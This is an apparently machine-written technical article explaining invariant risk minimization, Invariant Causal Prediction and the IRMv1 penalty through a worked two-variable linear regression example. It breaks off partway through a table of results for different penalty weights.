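# Invariant risk minimization and its out-of-distribution guarantees for linear regression

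## Linear prediction when the data source changes

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) is a method for training a predictive model on data from several sources, intended to produce a model that also works on unsampled sources. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues proposed it in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) to learn what several datasets have in common while ignoring their accidental differences. For linear regression, they gave a theorem that extends such a common pattern from the observed sources to unobserved ones. Bottou later added on his page for the paper that making the idea work at scale "remains a thorny problem".

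The problem that IRM addresses already arises in ordinary linear regression. A regression line summarizes correlations in its training data, and some of those correlations may hold only in the place or year the data were collected. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) repeats a familiar example from earlier work on image recognition, in which a classifier fails on photographs of cows on a beach because it learned to recognize the grass behind most cows. The usual theory of fitting doesn't cover such failures because it assumes that past and future examples all come from one distribution.

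### Environments, risks and interventions

An environment is a source of data, such as a hospital or one year of sales records, with its own joint distribution of the inputs X and the target Y. Some papers call it a domain. The training environments are the observed ones; others may appear at test time. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) had already used this set-up in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, assuming that each data point is labelled with the environment it came from. In one of their applications, the first environment contains ordinary measurements of gene activity and the second contains measurements from experiments that knocked genes out. The analyst need not know what caused the environments to differ, but they do have to differ. Splitting a single dataset in half at random gives two samples from the same environment.

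The risk of a prediction rule f in environment e is its expected loss there. With squared error, which is the loss throughout unless another is named, this is

R_e(f) = E[(Y − f(X))²], with the expectation taken over environment e.

Empirical risk minimization (ERM) fits one rule to the pooled data of all training environments, which for linear rules means pooled least squares. The out-of-distribution (OOD) risk of f is the largest value of R_e(f) over all environments that may occur, seen or unseen. No rule can do well on arbitrary test data, so we have to limit which environments this set includes, and *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* points out that we make our assumptions by choosing the set.

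Structural equation models can describe the set of environments. Such a model has one equation per variable, which computes the variable from its direct causes (its parents) and a noise term. The noise terms are independent of each other. No variable causes itself, even indirectly, so one can generate a data point by evaluating the equations in causal order. An intervention produces a new environment by replacing one or more of the equations. It may fix a variable at a constant, change the amount of noise, or change the equation entirely. Current work still uses this framework. The classical example in *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (2026) is a linear structural equation model in which each intervention adds a random shift to the variables.

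### A regression that fails

Take two inputs, one a cause of the target and the other an effect of it:

X1 = N1, where N1 has variance s

Y = X1 + N_Y, where N_Y has variance s

X2 = Y + N2, where N2 has variance 1

All noise terms have mean zero, so the regressions need no intercept. The two training environments have s = 10 and s = 20. Changing s affects the noise in the first two equations but not the third. The example comes from Arjovsky and colleagues, who write the variance s as σ(e).

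Least squares depends only on second moments, and the equations yield them directly: E[X1²] = s, E[X1·X2] = s, E[X2²] = 2s + 1, E[X1·Y] = s and E[X2·Y] = 2s. The coefficients a on X1 and b on X2 that minimize the risk in one environment therefore solve

s·a + s·b = s

s·a + (2s + 1)·b = 2s

The first equation gives a + b = 1. Subtracting it from the second leaves (s + 1)·b = s, so

a = 1/(s + 1) and b = s/(s + 1).

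X1 differs from Y by an error of variance s, and X2 differs from Y by an error of variance 1. The regression weights each in inverse proportion to its error variance, so X2 gets 10/11 of the weight when s = 10 and 20/21 when s = 20.

Pooling the two environments in equal amounts averages their moments. Every moment above is linear in s, so the average is what a single environment with s = 15 would have, and pooled least squares returns 1/16 on X1 and 15/16 on X2. (Unequal sample sizes would shift the effective s somewhere else between 10 and 20.)

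To get the risk of any linear rule, substitute the equations into its error:

Y − aX1 − bX2 = (1 − a − b)·X1 + (1 − b)·N_Y − b·N2

The three terms are independent, so the risk is s(1 − a − b)² + s(1 − b)² + b². For the pooled rule, the first term is zero and the other two add up to (s + 225)/256, which is about 0.92 at s = 10 and about 0.96 at s = 20. The best linear rule for an environment has risk s/(s + 1), which is 0.91 at s = 10, so the pooled rule's risk there is about one percent higher. The rule "predict X1", with a = 1 and b = 0, has risk s, which is 10 in the first environment and 20 in the second, so nobody would choose it based on the training data.

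Now suppose that the test environment keeps s = 10 and replaces the third equation by X2 = −Y + N2, as if someone had wired a meter the wrong way round. The error of a linear rule becomes

Y − aX1 − bX2 = (1 − a + b)·X1 + (1 + b)·N_Y − b·N2

With a = 1/16 and b = 15/16 the factors are 30/16, 31/16 and 15/16, and the risk of the pooled rule is

10·(900/256) + 10·(961/256) + 225/256 = 18835/256 ≈ 73.6.

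The rule "predict X1" does not use X2 and still has risk 10. Even a rule that always predicts zero does better than the pooled regression, with risk 2s = 20.

Over these three environments, the pooled rule has an OOD risk of 73.6, while "predict X1" has an OOD risk of 20, which occurs at s = 20. Without the reversed environment, the pooled rule's OOD risk falls to 0.96, while that of "predict X1" remains 20. The case for predicting from X1 therefore rests on the causal assumption that the equation for X2 might change while Y still depends on X1 in the same way. If only s changes at test time, the pooled rule still has the lower risk except at small values of s.

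X2 is endogenous, meaning that it correlates with the noise in the target's equation, because it contains N_Y by construction. *Invariant quantile regression for heterogeneous environments* (2026) refers to the "curse of endogeneity", which breaks the assumptions behind most least-squares methods. Within one environment, least squares still finds the best linear predictor, but its coefficients do not match the equation that generates Y, where X1 has coefficient 1 and X2 does not appear. Because the bias depends on s, the best linear predictor also changes between environments. The example therefore differs from covariate shift, where the distribution of the inputs changes but the distribution of Y given the inputs does not. Under pure covariate shift, a correctly specified linear regression has the same best coefficients in every environment, so IRM is not needed to find them.

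### Why more data does not repair it

All the numbers so far are population quantities, meaning expectations under the exact distributions, as if each environment supplied infinitely many data points. In practice an analyst averages over a finite sample, and these averages approach the expectations as the sample grows. A method can fail at the population level or because the sample is finite. Pooled least squares fails here at the population level. With a million points from each training environment, its coefficients would be very close to 1/16 and 15/16, and its risk in the reversed environment would still be about 73.6.

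Finite samples also complicate any method that looks for relations shared by all environments. Regressing Y on X1 alone gives a population slope of exactly 1 at both s = 10 and s = 20. The slope estimated from n points has a standard error of roughly 1/√n in either environment, or about 0.03 for a thousand points. Two such samples will almost never give identical slopes, so a method that requires exact agreement between populations needs to allow some tolerance when applied to data.

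### Training for the worst observed environment

Since the OOD risk is a maximum over environments, one might try to minimize the maximum risk over the training environments, which is a standard form of robust optimization. A common version minimizes the largest value of R_e(f) − r_e over these environments. Subtracting the baseline r_e can keep a noisy environment from dominating the maximum.

Proposition 2 of Arjovsky and colleagues shows how little this changes. Rewrite the task with an extra variable M: minimize M subject to R_e(f) − r_e ≤ M for every training environment. The Lagrangian, which adds each constraint with a multiplier λ_e, is

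M + Σ λ_e·(R_e(f) − r_e − M).

Suppose the risks are differentiable and the constraints satisfy the usual regularity (Karush–Kuhn–Tucker) conditions. Then there are multipliers λ_e ≥ 0 for which the gradient with respect to f is zero at the solution f*:

Σ λ_e·∇R_e(f*) = 0.

The baselines are constants, so they disappear when differentiated, and setting the derivative with respect to M to zero makes the multipliers sum to 1. The robust solution is therefore a stationary point of a weighted average of the training risks. For least squares, the risks are convex, so it minimizes that average. With the right weights, ERM on reweighted data could find the same rule.

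In the two-variable example, a weighted average of the two training risks equals the risk in an environment whose s is the same weighted average of 10 and 20. Whatever the baselines, the procedure therefore returns a rule whose coefficient b on X2 lies between 10/11 and 20/21, with a = 1 − b. In the reversed environment, such a rule has risk 51b² + 20b + 10, which runs from 70.3 to 75.3 over that range. With the baselines at zero, the procedure does slightly worse than ERM. Every linear rule has at least as much risk at s = 20 as at s = 10, so the procedure fits only the noisier environment and relies more heavily on X2 than ERM does.

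| Rule | Weight on X1 | Weight on X2 | Risk, s = 10 | Risk, s = 20 | Risk, s = 10 with X2 reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Predict X1 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Pooled least squares | 1/16 | 15/16 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 73.6 |
| Smallest worst training risk | 1/21 | 20/21 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 75.3 |

Adding mixtures of the training environments to the set does not change the worst-case risk, because the risk on a mixture is a weighted average of the risks in the separate environments and cannot exceed the largest of them. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* therefore calls this kind of training risk interpolation. It proposes going beyond the observed range by allowing some weights to be negative, while all the weights still sum to 1. In the limit where the weights can be arbitrarily negative, this method requires equal risk in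 all training environments.

This extension can help when the training environments differ in the right way, but it makes matters worse in this example. Weights of −1 on the first environment and 2 on the second are equivalent to fitting an environment with s = 30, where X2 gets a coefficient of 30/31. The only linear rule with equal risk at s = 10 and s = 20 is "predict X2", which has a risk of 1 in both and 81 in the reversed environment. According to the paper itself, IRM has the advantage when some environments are intrinsically noisier than others, as the second one is here.

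X1 stands out in the training data because its regression slope is stable, even though its risk doubles from the first environment to the second. The slope of Y on X1 alone is 1 at both values of s and in the reversed environment. The slope of Y on X2 alone is 20/21 at s = 10 and 40/41 at s = 20, a difference of just over two percent, but it becomes −20/21 when the meter is reversed.

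## The causal invariance principle

The slope of Y on X1 stays at 1 throughout the two-variable example because no environment changes how the mean of Y depends on X1. The causal invariance principle generalizes this: if interventions leave the equation of Y unchanged, the expected value of Y given its direct causes is the same in every environment. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, traces the idea to a 1943 paper by the economist Trygve Haavelmo. *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (2020) lists autonomy and modularity as other names for it.

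### Derivation from the structural equations

Write the equation of Y as Y = f(P, N_Y), where P stands for the parents of Y. Because the causal graph has no cycles, P depends only on the other noise terms, so N_Y is independent of P. Learning that P = p therefore tells us nothing about N_Y, and

E[Y | P = p] = E[f(p, N_Y)].

The right-hand side depends only on the function f and the distribution of N_Y. An intervention on another variable may change how often P = p occurs, but not the average of Y when it does. The whole distribution of Y given P = p stays the same for the same reason. If the noise is additive, so that Y = g(P) + N_Y with E[N_Y] = 0, the mean of Y given P = p is g(p). The variance of N_Y can then also change without affecting this mean, as in the two-variable example when s goes from 10 to 20.

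The argument applies only to the full set of direct causes, not to indirect ones. Suppose A causes X1 and X1 causes Y. An intervention that cuts X1 off from A changes the regression of Y on A, although the equation for Y stays the same. Omitting one of two direct causes can also break the invariance, because the coefficient on the remaining cause then includes part of the omitted one's effect, and the size of that part depends on how the two causes correlate.

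### Hidden common causes

A hidden variable that influences both Y and one of its parents breaks the step in which N_Y is independent of P. Take an unobserved H with variance 1, and let

X = H + N_X, where N_X has variance v

Y = X + H + N_Y

An analyst who sees only X and Y faces a noise term H + N_Y that correlates with X. The slope of Y on X is

E[XY]/E[X²] = (2 + v)/(1 + v) = 1 + 1/(1 + v),

which is 1.5 for v = 1 and 1.1 for v = 9. If an experimenter set X at random, the slope would be 1. All three environments have the same equation for Y, yet the conditional mean of Y given X differs between them. (A hidden cause of Y that influences none of its parents does no harm, since it only adds to the noise.)

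The difference Y − X = H + N_Y still has the same distribution in every environment that does not change H or N_Y. Peters and colleagues build a variant of their method on this weaker property, which allows the residual to correlate with the inputs. Ordinary regression then no longer finds the right coefficients, so the variant is much harder to compute.

### Valid environments

Arjovsky and colleagues assume that all environments come from interventions on one structural equation model, and they call an intervention valid if it meets three conditions.

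- **The causal graph remains acyclic.** This excludes feedback. If X1 began to depend on X2 in the two-variable example, N_Y would pass through Y and X2 into X1, and X1 would no longer be independent of it.
- **The mean of Y given its parents stays the same.** This excludes a slope of 2 instead of 1, a constant added to Y, or an experimenter fixing Y by hand.
- **The variance of Y given its parents stays within a finite range.** This excludes unlimited noise in the target, which would give every rule an infinite OOD risk and leave nothing to compare. The paper notes that one can drop this condition by subtracting a suitable baseline from the risk in each environment.

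The reversed meter is a valid environment under this definition, and so is the paper's own example, which sets X2 to one million. Peters and colleagues allowed no intervention on Y. Their assumption rules out the two training environments with s = 10 and s = 20, because the noise in Y differs between them.

Whether the conditional mean stays fixed depends on the application. *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* mentions a version of this problem that economists call the Lucas critique. People adapt to a new policy, so relations estimated under the old policy may no longer hold. An analyst can also break the invariance by accident when splitting one dataset into environments. Peters and colleagues show that it is safe to split on a variable that Y does not influence, such as one that precedes Y in time. Splitting on X2 breaks the invariance because data points with a high X2 tend to have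 a high N_Y, so the mean of Y given X1 is higher in that part of the data than in the rest.

### Why the causal regression minimizes OOD risk

For linear models there is a short proof that regression on the parents has the smallest OOD risk, provided that interventions can set all the inputs to arbitrary values. Collect the inputs in a vector X and write

Y = γ·X + N_Y,

where γ has a zero for every input that is not a parent of Y. Let N_Y have mean zero, and let B be the upper limit of its variance over all valid environments. The error of the rule γ·X is N_Y in every valid environment, so its OOD risk is B.

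Now take any other linear rule v·X and an environment that fixes the inputs at a vector a. There Y = γ·a + N_Y, and the risk of the rule is

((γ − v)·a)² + Var(N_Y).

If a = t(γ − v) for some number t, the first term becomes t²·|γ − v|⁴, which grows without limit as t increases. Every linear rule except γ·X therefore has infinite OOD risk. In the two-variable example, holding X2 at a million raises the risk of the pooled least-squares rule to about 880 billion at s = 10, while "predict X1" still has a risk of 10.

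Nonlinear rules cannot do better either. If a rule f differs from γ·X at even one point a, then its risk is B + (f(a) − γ·a)², which exceeds B, in the environment that fixes the inputs at a and sets the noise variance to its upper limit. This version of the argument does not require setting the inputs to large values. Fixing X2 removes its dependence on Y, so X2 carries no information about N_Y and putting weight on it can only increase the risk.

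Large values matter when interventions shift the inputs without removing the dependence of X2 on Y. *Causality and Generalizability* (2021) shows that the causal function has the smallest worst-case risk if all the interventions remove confounding. It also shows that, in a linear setting, the causal function is the only one with the smallest worst-case risk if the interventions create unbounded variability in every direction of the inputs. *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (2015) likewise proves that predicting from an invariant set of inputs is optimal when an adversary picks the test task.

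The conclusion can fail when shifts are limited. If s = 10 and the environments displace X2 by at most 1, "predict X2" has a risk of at most 2, while "predict X1" has a risk of 10.

### Invariant predictors that are not causal

Arjovsky and colleagues also state, without proof, a stronger claim that a predictor is invariant across all valid environments if and only if it has the smallest possible OOD risk, and if and only if it predicts the mean of Y given Y's parents. The argument above supports the equivalence between having the smallest OOD risk and predicting this mean. The equivalence with invariance needs a qualification, because a constant predictor can also be invariant.

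If the representation Φ maps every input to zero, any linear regression w on top of it predicts zero. Every w is then optimal in every environment, so the definition of an invariant predictor holds trivially. But this predictor has infinite OOD risk, because an intervention can make X1, and with it Y, arbitrarily large. The paper notes elsewhere that regression on an empty set of inputs is invariant but predicts poorly.

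For linear rules, zero is the only exception. If v·X is an invariant rule, rescaling it cannot lower its risk in any environment, since rescaling only changes w. Setting the derivative with respect to the scale to zero gives

E[(v·X)(Y − v·X)] = 0.

In an environment that fixes the inputs at a, this condition becomes

(v·a)·((γ − v)·a) = 0.

If v and γ − v were both nonzero, each factor would vanish only on a hyperplane through the origin. Two hyperplanes cannot cover the whole space, so some a would violate the condition. Hence v = 0 or v = γ. The equivalence holds for linear rules if we exclude the zero rule or require the invariant rule with the lowest risk.

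The claim is correct as stated if w can be any function, including a constant, and interventions can set the inputs to any value. The best prediction in the environment X = a is γ·a, so w(Φ(a)) must equal γ·a for every a. A constant therefore satisfies the invariance condition only over a smaller set of environments in which the mean of Y is the same, such as s = 10 and s = 20.

*Causality-oriented robustness* (2023) shows a result with the same structure for a linear method called DRIG. As the required robustness goes to infinity, DRIG's solution is the lowest-risk coefficient vector among those that satisfy a gradient-invariance condition. This vector is the causal one under the added assumptions that the perturbations in the training environments reach all directions of the input space and do not act directly on the target.

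### Invariant Causal Prediction

Invariant Causal Prediction (ICP), the method of Peters and colleagues, applies the principle in reverse. The parents of Y give the same regression in every environment, so ICP looks for sets of inputs with that property:

1. Choose an error level α, such as 0.05.
2. For every subset of the inputs, including the empty one, test the hypothesis that the regression of Y on that subset has the same coefficients and the same residual distribution in all environments.
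3. Keep the subsets that pass the test, and output the inputs that all of them contain.

One version of the test leaves out each environment in turn, fits least squares to the data from the others, and predicts Y in the one left out. With Gaussian noise, Chow's test then checks whether the prediction errors are larger than expected by chance. ICP rejects the subset if Chow's test rejects in any environment at level α divided by the number of environments. A faster approximate version fits one regression to the pooled data and compares the means and variances of the residuals across environments.

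The true set of parents is one of the subsets tested, and a valid test wrongly rejects it with probability at most α. The output is the intersection of all accepted subsets, so whenever the test accepts the true set, the output contains only true parents, whatever the test decides about the other subsets. This guarantee therefore holds with probability at least 1 − α, regardless of how many subsets are tested. Combining the confidence regions of all accepted subsets also gives a region for the causal coefficients, with coverage of at least 1 − 2α.

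To follow the steps on numbers, change the two-variable example so that N_Y has variance 1 in both environments, while X1 keeps its variances of 10 and 20. With unlimited data the four subsets give these results:

| Subset | Coefficients, Var(X1) = 10 | Coefficients, Var(X1) = 20 | Residual variances | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | none | none | 11 and 21 | Reject |
| X1 | 1 | 1 | 1 and 1 | Keep |
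| X2 | 11/12 | 21/22 | 11/12 and 21/22 | Reject |
| X1 and X2 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 | Keep |

The two accepted subsets have X1 in common, and ICP correctly outputs X1. The pair passes because neither environment changes the equation for X2. It would have failed if a training environment had used a different equation for X2. A procedure that took the accepted subset with the lowest risk would use both inputs, since that halves the risk from 1 to 1/2. If the meter were then reversed, with Var(X1) = 10, the risk of the two-input predictor would rise to 12.5, while the risk of predicting X1 would stay at 1.

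Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, quotes the philosopher James Woodward, for whom a generalization is causal exactly when it is invariant under some appropriate set of interventions. In the table, the regression on X1 and X2 is invariant across both observed environments, but changing X2 does not change Y. Woodward's criterion requires invariance under interventions on the inputs themselves, while data from a few environments show invariance only under the changes that happened to occur in them. Lopez-Paz, who co-wrote the original IRM paper, stresses that there is no general recipe for choosing the environments. His essay argues philosophically for the link between invariance and causation but does not prove a new theorem about it.

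ICP identifies no causal predictors in the original two-variable example. The noise in Y changes with s, so even X1 fails the test on residuals, and with enough data ICP rejects all four subsets. Bühlmann suggests testing only the coefficients when residual distributions vary between environments, but the output is still empty here. Y has mean zero in both environments, so the empty subset passes, which makes the intersection of the accepted subsets empty.

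**When ICP finds all the parents.** For linear Gaussian models with unlimited data, Peters and colleagues prove that any one of the following is sufficient:

- For every variable other than Y, some experiment fixes that variable alone at a value different from its usual mean.
- For every variable other than Y, some experiment shifts or rescales the noise of that variable alone.
- A single additional environment randomly perturbs the noise of all these variables at once.

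Intervening on a single parent of Y can also be enough to identify all of its parents. This works if the coefficients take generic values and that parent receives a direct arrow from each of the others, with no path leading back to them. Interventions on the effects of Y only rule those effects out as parents.

Without the requirement that a fixed value differ from the usual mean, ICP can miss the parents of Y even when experiments have been done on all of them. Let A and B be the parents, with Y = A + B + N_Y, A = N_A and B = −A + N_B, where N_A and N_B have the same distribution with mean zero. In the undisturbed system, A cancels out and Y = N_B + N_Y. Fixing A at zero leaves this unchanged, and fixing B at zero gives Y = N_A + N_Y. The distribution of Y is the same in all three cases, so the empty subset passes and ICP reports no parents.

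With d inputs, ICP may have to test 2^d subsets, which is 1,024 for ten inputs and more than a billion for thirty. It can stop early if the empty subset passes, but Bühlmann notes that in the worst case it has to test every subset. Assuming at most k parents reduces the number of subsets to the order of d^k. Screening the inputs first with the lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, can also reduce the number. If the screening keeps all the parents with probability at least 1 − α, the overall confidence falls to 1 − 2α.

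ICP is conservative and errs toward omitting parents rather than including false ones. If the environments are all identical, the empty subset passes the invariance test, so ICP reports no causal parents. In the gene-knockout application that Bühlmann summarizes, the data covered 6,170 yeast genes, with 160 ordinary measurements and 1,479 knockouts. After a correction for the number of target genes, ICP reported eight causal links, six of which were true strong effects.

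ICP can also be conservative when its assumptions are violated. If there are hidden common causes, it may select an indirect cause of Y, but Bühlmann reports that, with probability at least 1 − α, every variable it selects is still a direct or indirect cause. This guarantee requires faithfulness, meaning that no effects cancel out by coincidence the way they did for A and B.

### Four kinds of invariance

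Methods that look for something constant across environments differ in whether that is the distribution of the features, the mean of Y given the features, the full distribution of Y given the features, or the distribution of the residual. The table compares these four criteria for three rules in the original training environments, s = 10 and s = 20, and for "predict X1" in the modified example, where N_Y always has variance 1.

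| Rule | Distribution of the feature | Mean of Y given the feature | Distribution of Y given the feature | Distribution of the residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict X1 | Changes | Same | Changes | Changes |
| Predict X2 | Changes | Changes | Changes | Same |
| Always predict 0 | Same | Same | Changes | Changes |
| Predict X1, N_Y with variance 1 | Changes | Same | Same | Same |

Many domain adaptation methods, which train on labelled data from one source for use on unlabelled data from another, try to give the features the same distribution in both. In the two-variable example, this requirement rules out every nonzero linear combination of X1 and X2, because the variance of aX1 + bX2 is s·((a + b)² + b²) + b², which grows with s unless a and b are both zero.

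Matching features can also do harm when the relation between inputs and target is perfectly stable. Arjovsky and colleagues describe a classification task where half of the source examples are positive, against nine in ten of the target examples. Features with equal distributions force the classifier to predict "positive" equally often in both places. If it does so half the time, as fits the source, it can be right on at most 60 percent of the target examples. (The paper prints 20 percent, which does not follow from its numbers.)

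A prediction rule can have the same residual distribution across environments without being causal. Predicting that Y equals X2 leaves a residual of −N2 in both training environments, so this rule passes a test based only on the distribution of residuals. ICP rejects the rule because it also requires the residual to be independent of the inputs used, and −N2 correlates with X2.

Under squared error, the best prediction is the conditional mean, so IRM requires only that the mean of Y given the features be the same in every environment. This is a weaker condition than requiring the full conditional distribution to be the same, because the noise level can change while the mean stays fixed. IRM can therefore accept X1 in the original example, where ICP cannot.

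When the target has two classes, the distinction disappears because the mean is the probability of one class, which determines the whole distribution. Lopez-Paz therefore writes the IRM condition for classification with unrestricted w as conditional independence of Y and the environment given Φ(X).

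## The IRM objective and its practical version

IRM makes invariance a constraint on training. Arjovsky and colleagues split the predictor into a representation Φ, which maps the inputs to features, and a final regression w, which maps the features to a prediction. The combined predictor is w∘Φ, meaning w(Φ(X)), and IRM is the following problem:

minimize Σ R_e(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to R_e(w∘Φ) ≤ R_e(w̄∘Φ) for every regression w̄ and every training environment e.

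The sum runs over the training environments, so the first line alone is ERM with equal weight on each environment. The second line requires w to be optimal on top of Φ in each environment separately. Refitting w to data from any one environment, with Φ fixed, therefore could not lower the risk there.

In the two-variable example, the earlier regressions show which of the simplest representations satisfy the constraint. A Φ that keeps both inputs, or only X2, violates it because the best regression on Φ changes with s. A Φ that keeps only X1 satisfies it, as does the zero representation. The summed training risk is 30 for X1 and 60 for zero, so IRM selects X1 over zero.

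This list omits every mixture of the two inputs, and searching through them all is the hard part. The problem has two levels because each constraint contains its own optimization. A small change to Φ changes the best regression in every environment, and the constraints must hold again for the new Φ. The paper therefore derives IRMv1, a practical version with one objective that gradient descent can minimize directly.

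### From the constraint to a penalty

The derivation starts by replacing the constraint with a penalty:

Σ [R_e(w∘Φ) + λ·D(w, Φ, e)].

D measures how far w is from optimal in environment e, and λ ≥ 0 sets how much that matters. To use gradient descent, D should be differentiable in both Φ and w. From here on, w is linear, so least squares gives the best regression on Φ in environment e explicitly:

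w_e = E[Φ(X)Φ(X)ᵀ]⁻¹ E[Φ(X)Y].

An obvious choice for D is the squared distance |w − w_e|². To see why it works badly, take the features X1 and c·X2 and the regression w = (1, 0), which predicts X1 whatever c is. The representation elicits this invariant predictor only at c = 0. For any other c, the best regression is (1/(s+1), s/((s+1)c)), since a smaller feature needs a larger coefficient to have the same effect. The squared distance is then

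(s/(s+1))²·(1 + 1/c²),

which grows without limit as c approaches zero and then drops to zero at c = 0. Gradient descent on this penalty would push c away from the right answer. (Arjovsky and colleagues write that the penalty approaches zero for large c, but in this example it levels off at 0.83 for s = 10.) They also tried regularizing the inner regression, and even severe regularization did not fix the numerical problems.

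The matrix inverse causes the trouble, and multiplying it out removes it. A regression is optimal exactly when it satisfies the normal equations, so the paper measures by how much w violates them:

D_lin = |E[Φ(X)Φ(X)ᵀ]w − E[Φ(X)Y]|².

For the features X1 and c·X2, the violation is (0, −cs), so D_lin = c²s², which is smooth and decreases to zero as c does.

| c | Squared distance, s = 10 | D_lin, s = 10 |
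|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.83 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 83.5 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 8,265 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

D_lin has a different weakness. Multiplying the features by γ and dividing w by γ leaves every prediction unchanged but multiplies D_lin by γ². Pooled least squares, with weights 1/16 and 15/16, violates the normal equations by 5/16 in each training environment, so D_lin is about 0.1. Shrinking the features by a factor of 1,000 reduces this to about 0.0000001. The optimizer could therefore bring the penalty close to zero without making the predictor any more invariant.

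Fixing w removes this freedom. For any invertible matrix Ψ, the predictor w∘Φ equals (w∘Ψ⁻¹)∘(Ψ∘Φ), so a nonzero w can be replaced with any other nonzero vector by changing the representation to match. Choosing w in advance and optimizing only over Φ therefore loses no generality. With w fixed, shrinking Φ also shrinks the predictions, which changes the risk.

One permitted choice is w = (1, 0, …, 0), which predicts the first feature and ignores the rest. The other features can then only add to the penalty, so the optimizer can set them to zero, leaving a single feature and the scalar w = 1. The method now tests only whether multiplying the prediction by a constant would improve it. A theorem shows that this test is enough for linear predictors, even though it seems to drop most of the original constraint.

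### The orthogonality theorem

Write R_e(v) for the risk of the linear rule v·X, and suppose that R_e is convex and differentiable, as it is for squared error. The theorem states that v is an invariant predictor for some linear representation if and only if

v·∇R_e(v) = 0 in every environment considered.

**Invariance implies the condition.** Let v = Φᵀw, where w minimizes R_e(Φᵀw) in every environment. The derivative with respect to w must be zero, so Φ∇R_e(v) = 0. Therefore

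v·∇R_e(v) = wᵀΦ∇R_e(v) = 0.

**The condition implies invariance.** Let the representation be the single feature v·X, and let w be a scalar. The derivative of R_e(wv) with respect to w at w = 1 is v·∇R_e(v), which is zero by assumption. Since R_e is convex, w = 1 minimizes R_e(wv) in every environment, so v is invariant.

Representations other than the single feature v·X usually work too. The paper shows that Φ works exactly when its nullspace, the set of directions it maps to zero, is orthogonal to v and contains all the gradients ∇R_e(v). In the two-variable example, the gradient at (1, 0) is (0, −2s), so Φ must discard X2. At the zero rule, the gradient is −2(s, 2s), which points along (1, 2) in both environments. The feature 2X1 − X2 discards that direction and is uncorrelated with Y at every value of s, so its best coefficient is always zero. The zero rule is therefore invariant for a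 nonzero representation. The linear guarantee depends on how many independent features Φ can keep, although IRMv1 searches over only one.

With w fixed at 1, Φ itself becomes the predictor, and the result is IRMv1:

minimize Σ [R_e(Φ) + λ·|∇_w R_e(w·Φ)|²] over Φ, with the gradient taken at w = 1.

For squared error, the gradient is 2E[Φ(X)(Φ(X) − Y)], so the penalty is four times D_lin, and λ can absorb the factor of four. Writing the penalty as a gradient also extends it to other convex losses, such as the cross-entropy used in classification, and to nonlinear Φ. If the predictor has several outputs, the same scalar multiplies all of them.

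For nonlinear Φ, the scalar test is weaker than the original constraint with an unrestricted w. The zero representation passes the test even when the mean of Y differs between environments, so Arjovsky and colleagues rely on the risk term to rule it out. They left open whether other non-invariant predictors could pass the test and also have low risk. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* later traced failures on very simple problems to the weakness of the scalar test.

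### One ellipsoid per environment

For squared error, let M_e = E[XXᵀ] be the matrix of second moments of the inputs, assumed invertible, and let u_e be the least-squares coefficients in environment e. The orthogonality condition becomes

vᵀM_e v − vᵀM_e u_e = 0,

and completing the square gives

(v − u_e/2)ᵀ M_e (v − u_e/2) = u_eᵀM_e u_e/4.

This is an ellipsoid centred on half the least-squares vector, with the zero rule and u_e at opposite ends of a line through its centre. Any ray from the origin into the ellipsoid exits at one other point, which is the best scaling in environment e of the rules along that ray. Scaling a rule up would reduce its risk if it lies inside the ellipsoid, and scaling it down would if it lies outside. With only one environment, the constraint allows every correctly scaled rule, including least squares, so minimizing the risk returns least squares.

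An invariant predictor must lie on the ellipsoid of every training environment. The zero rule always does. The causal rule γ·X from the previous section also does if all environments are valid and all parents of Y are among the inputs, because its error is N_Y, which is independent of the parents. On the ellipsoid, the risk simplifies to E[Y²] − E[(v·X)²]. The zero rule has the highest possible risk there, E[Y²], and every other invariant predictor has lower risk in every training environment. The risk term in IRM therefore rules out the zero rule whenever another invariant predictor exists.

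Each extra environment typically lowers the dimension of the intersection by one. The intersection can consist of several separate pieces, one of which contains the zero rule in the paper's illustration. Having separate pieces makes IRMv1 non-convex even for linear rules and squared error, so the result of gradient descent can depend on its starting point.

### The two-variable example solved

For the rule aX1 + bX2, the moments from the start of the example turn the orthogonality condition into

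s·[(a + b)(a + b − 1) + b(b − 1)] + b² = 0.

At s = 10, this is an ellipse through (0, 0), (1, 0), the least-squares solution (1/11, 10/11) and the best regression on X2 alone, (0, 20/21). It contains infinitely many other rules.

Write Q for the expression in square brackets, which does not depend on s. The two training environments require

10Q + b² = 0 and 20Q + b² = 0.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives Q = 0, and then b = 0. With b = 0, Q is a(a − 1), so a is 0 or 1. The only invariant linear rules are therefore the zero rule and "predict X1". The risk term then selects "predict X1", which is (a, b) = (1, 0).

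The same steps work for any two different positive values of s, so at the population level even s = 10 and s = 10.1 would be enough. But the ellipse for s = 10 lies inside the one for s = 20 and touches it at the two solutions. Near (1, 0) the two curves are almost the same, so a rule can put some weight on X2 and still nearly satisfy both conditions.

### How large the penalty weight has to be

At λ = 0, IRMv1 is ERM with equally weighted environments. As λ goes to infinity, its solutions tend to those of IRM with a linear w. The two-variable example is small enough to work out what happens in between. In this example the penalty is

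4·[(10Q + b²)² + (20Q + b²)²].

For a given b, it is smallest at Q = −0.06b², where it equals 0.8b⁴. Near "predict X1", the summed risk falls by about 60b as b increases from zero, because X2 really does help in the training environments. The optimizer therefore trades a gain of 60b against a cost of 0.8λb⁴, and setting the derivative to zero gives

b³ ≈ 18.75/λ for large λ.

Reducing the weight on X2 by a factor of 10 takes a λ about 1,000 times larger. If the training environments had s = 10 and s = 11 instead, the same small weight on X2 would need a λ about 31 times larger again. Minimizing the full objective gives the following path for the original environments:

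| λ | Weight on X1 | Weight on X2 | Risk, s = 10 | Risk, s = 20 | Risk, s = 10 with X2 reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 73.6 |
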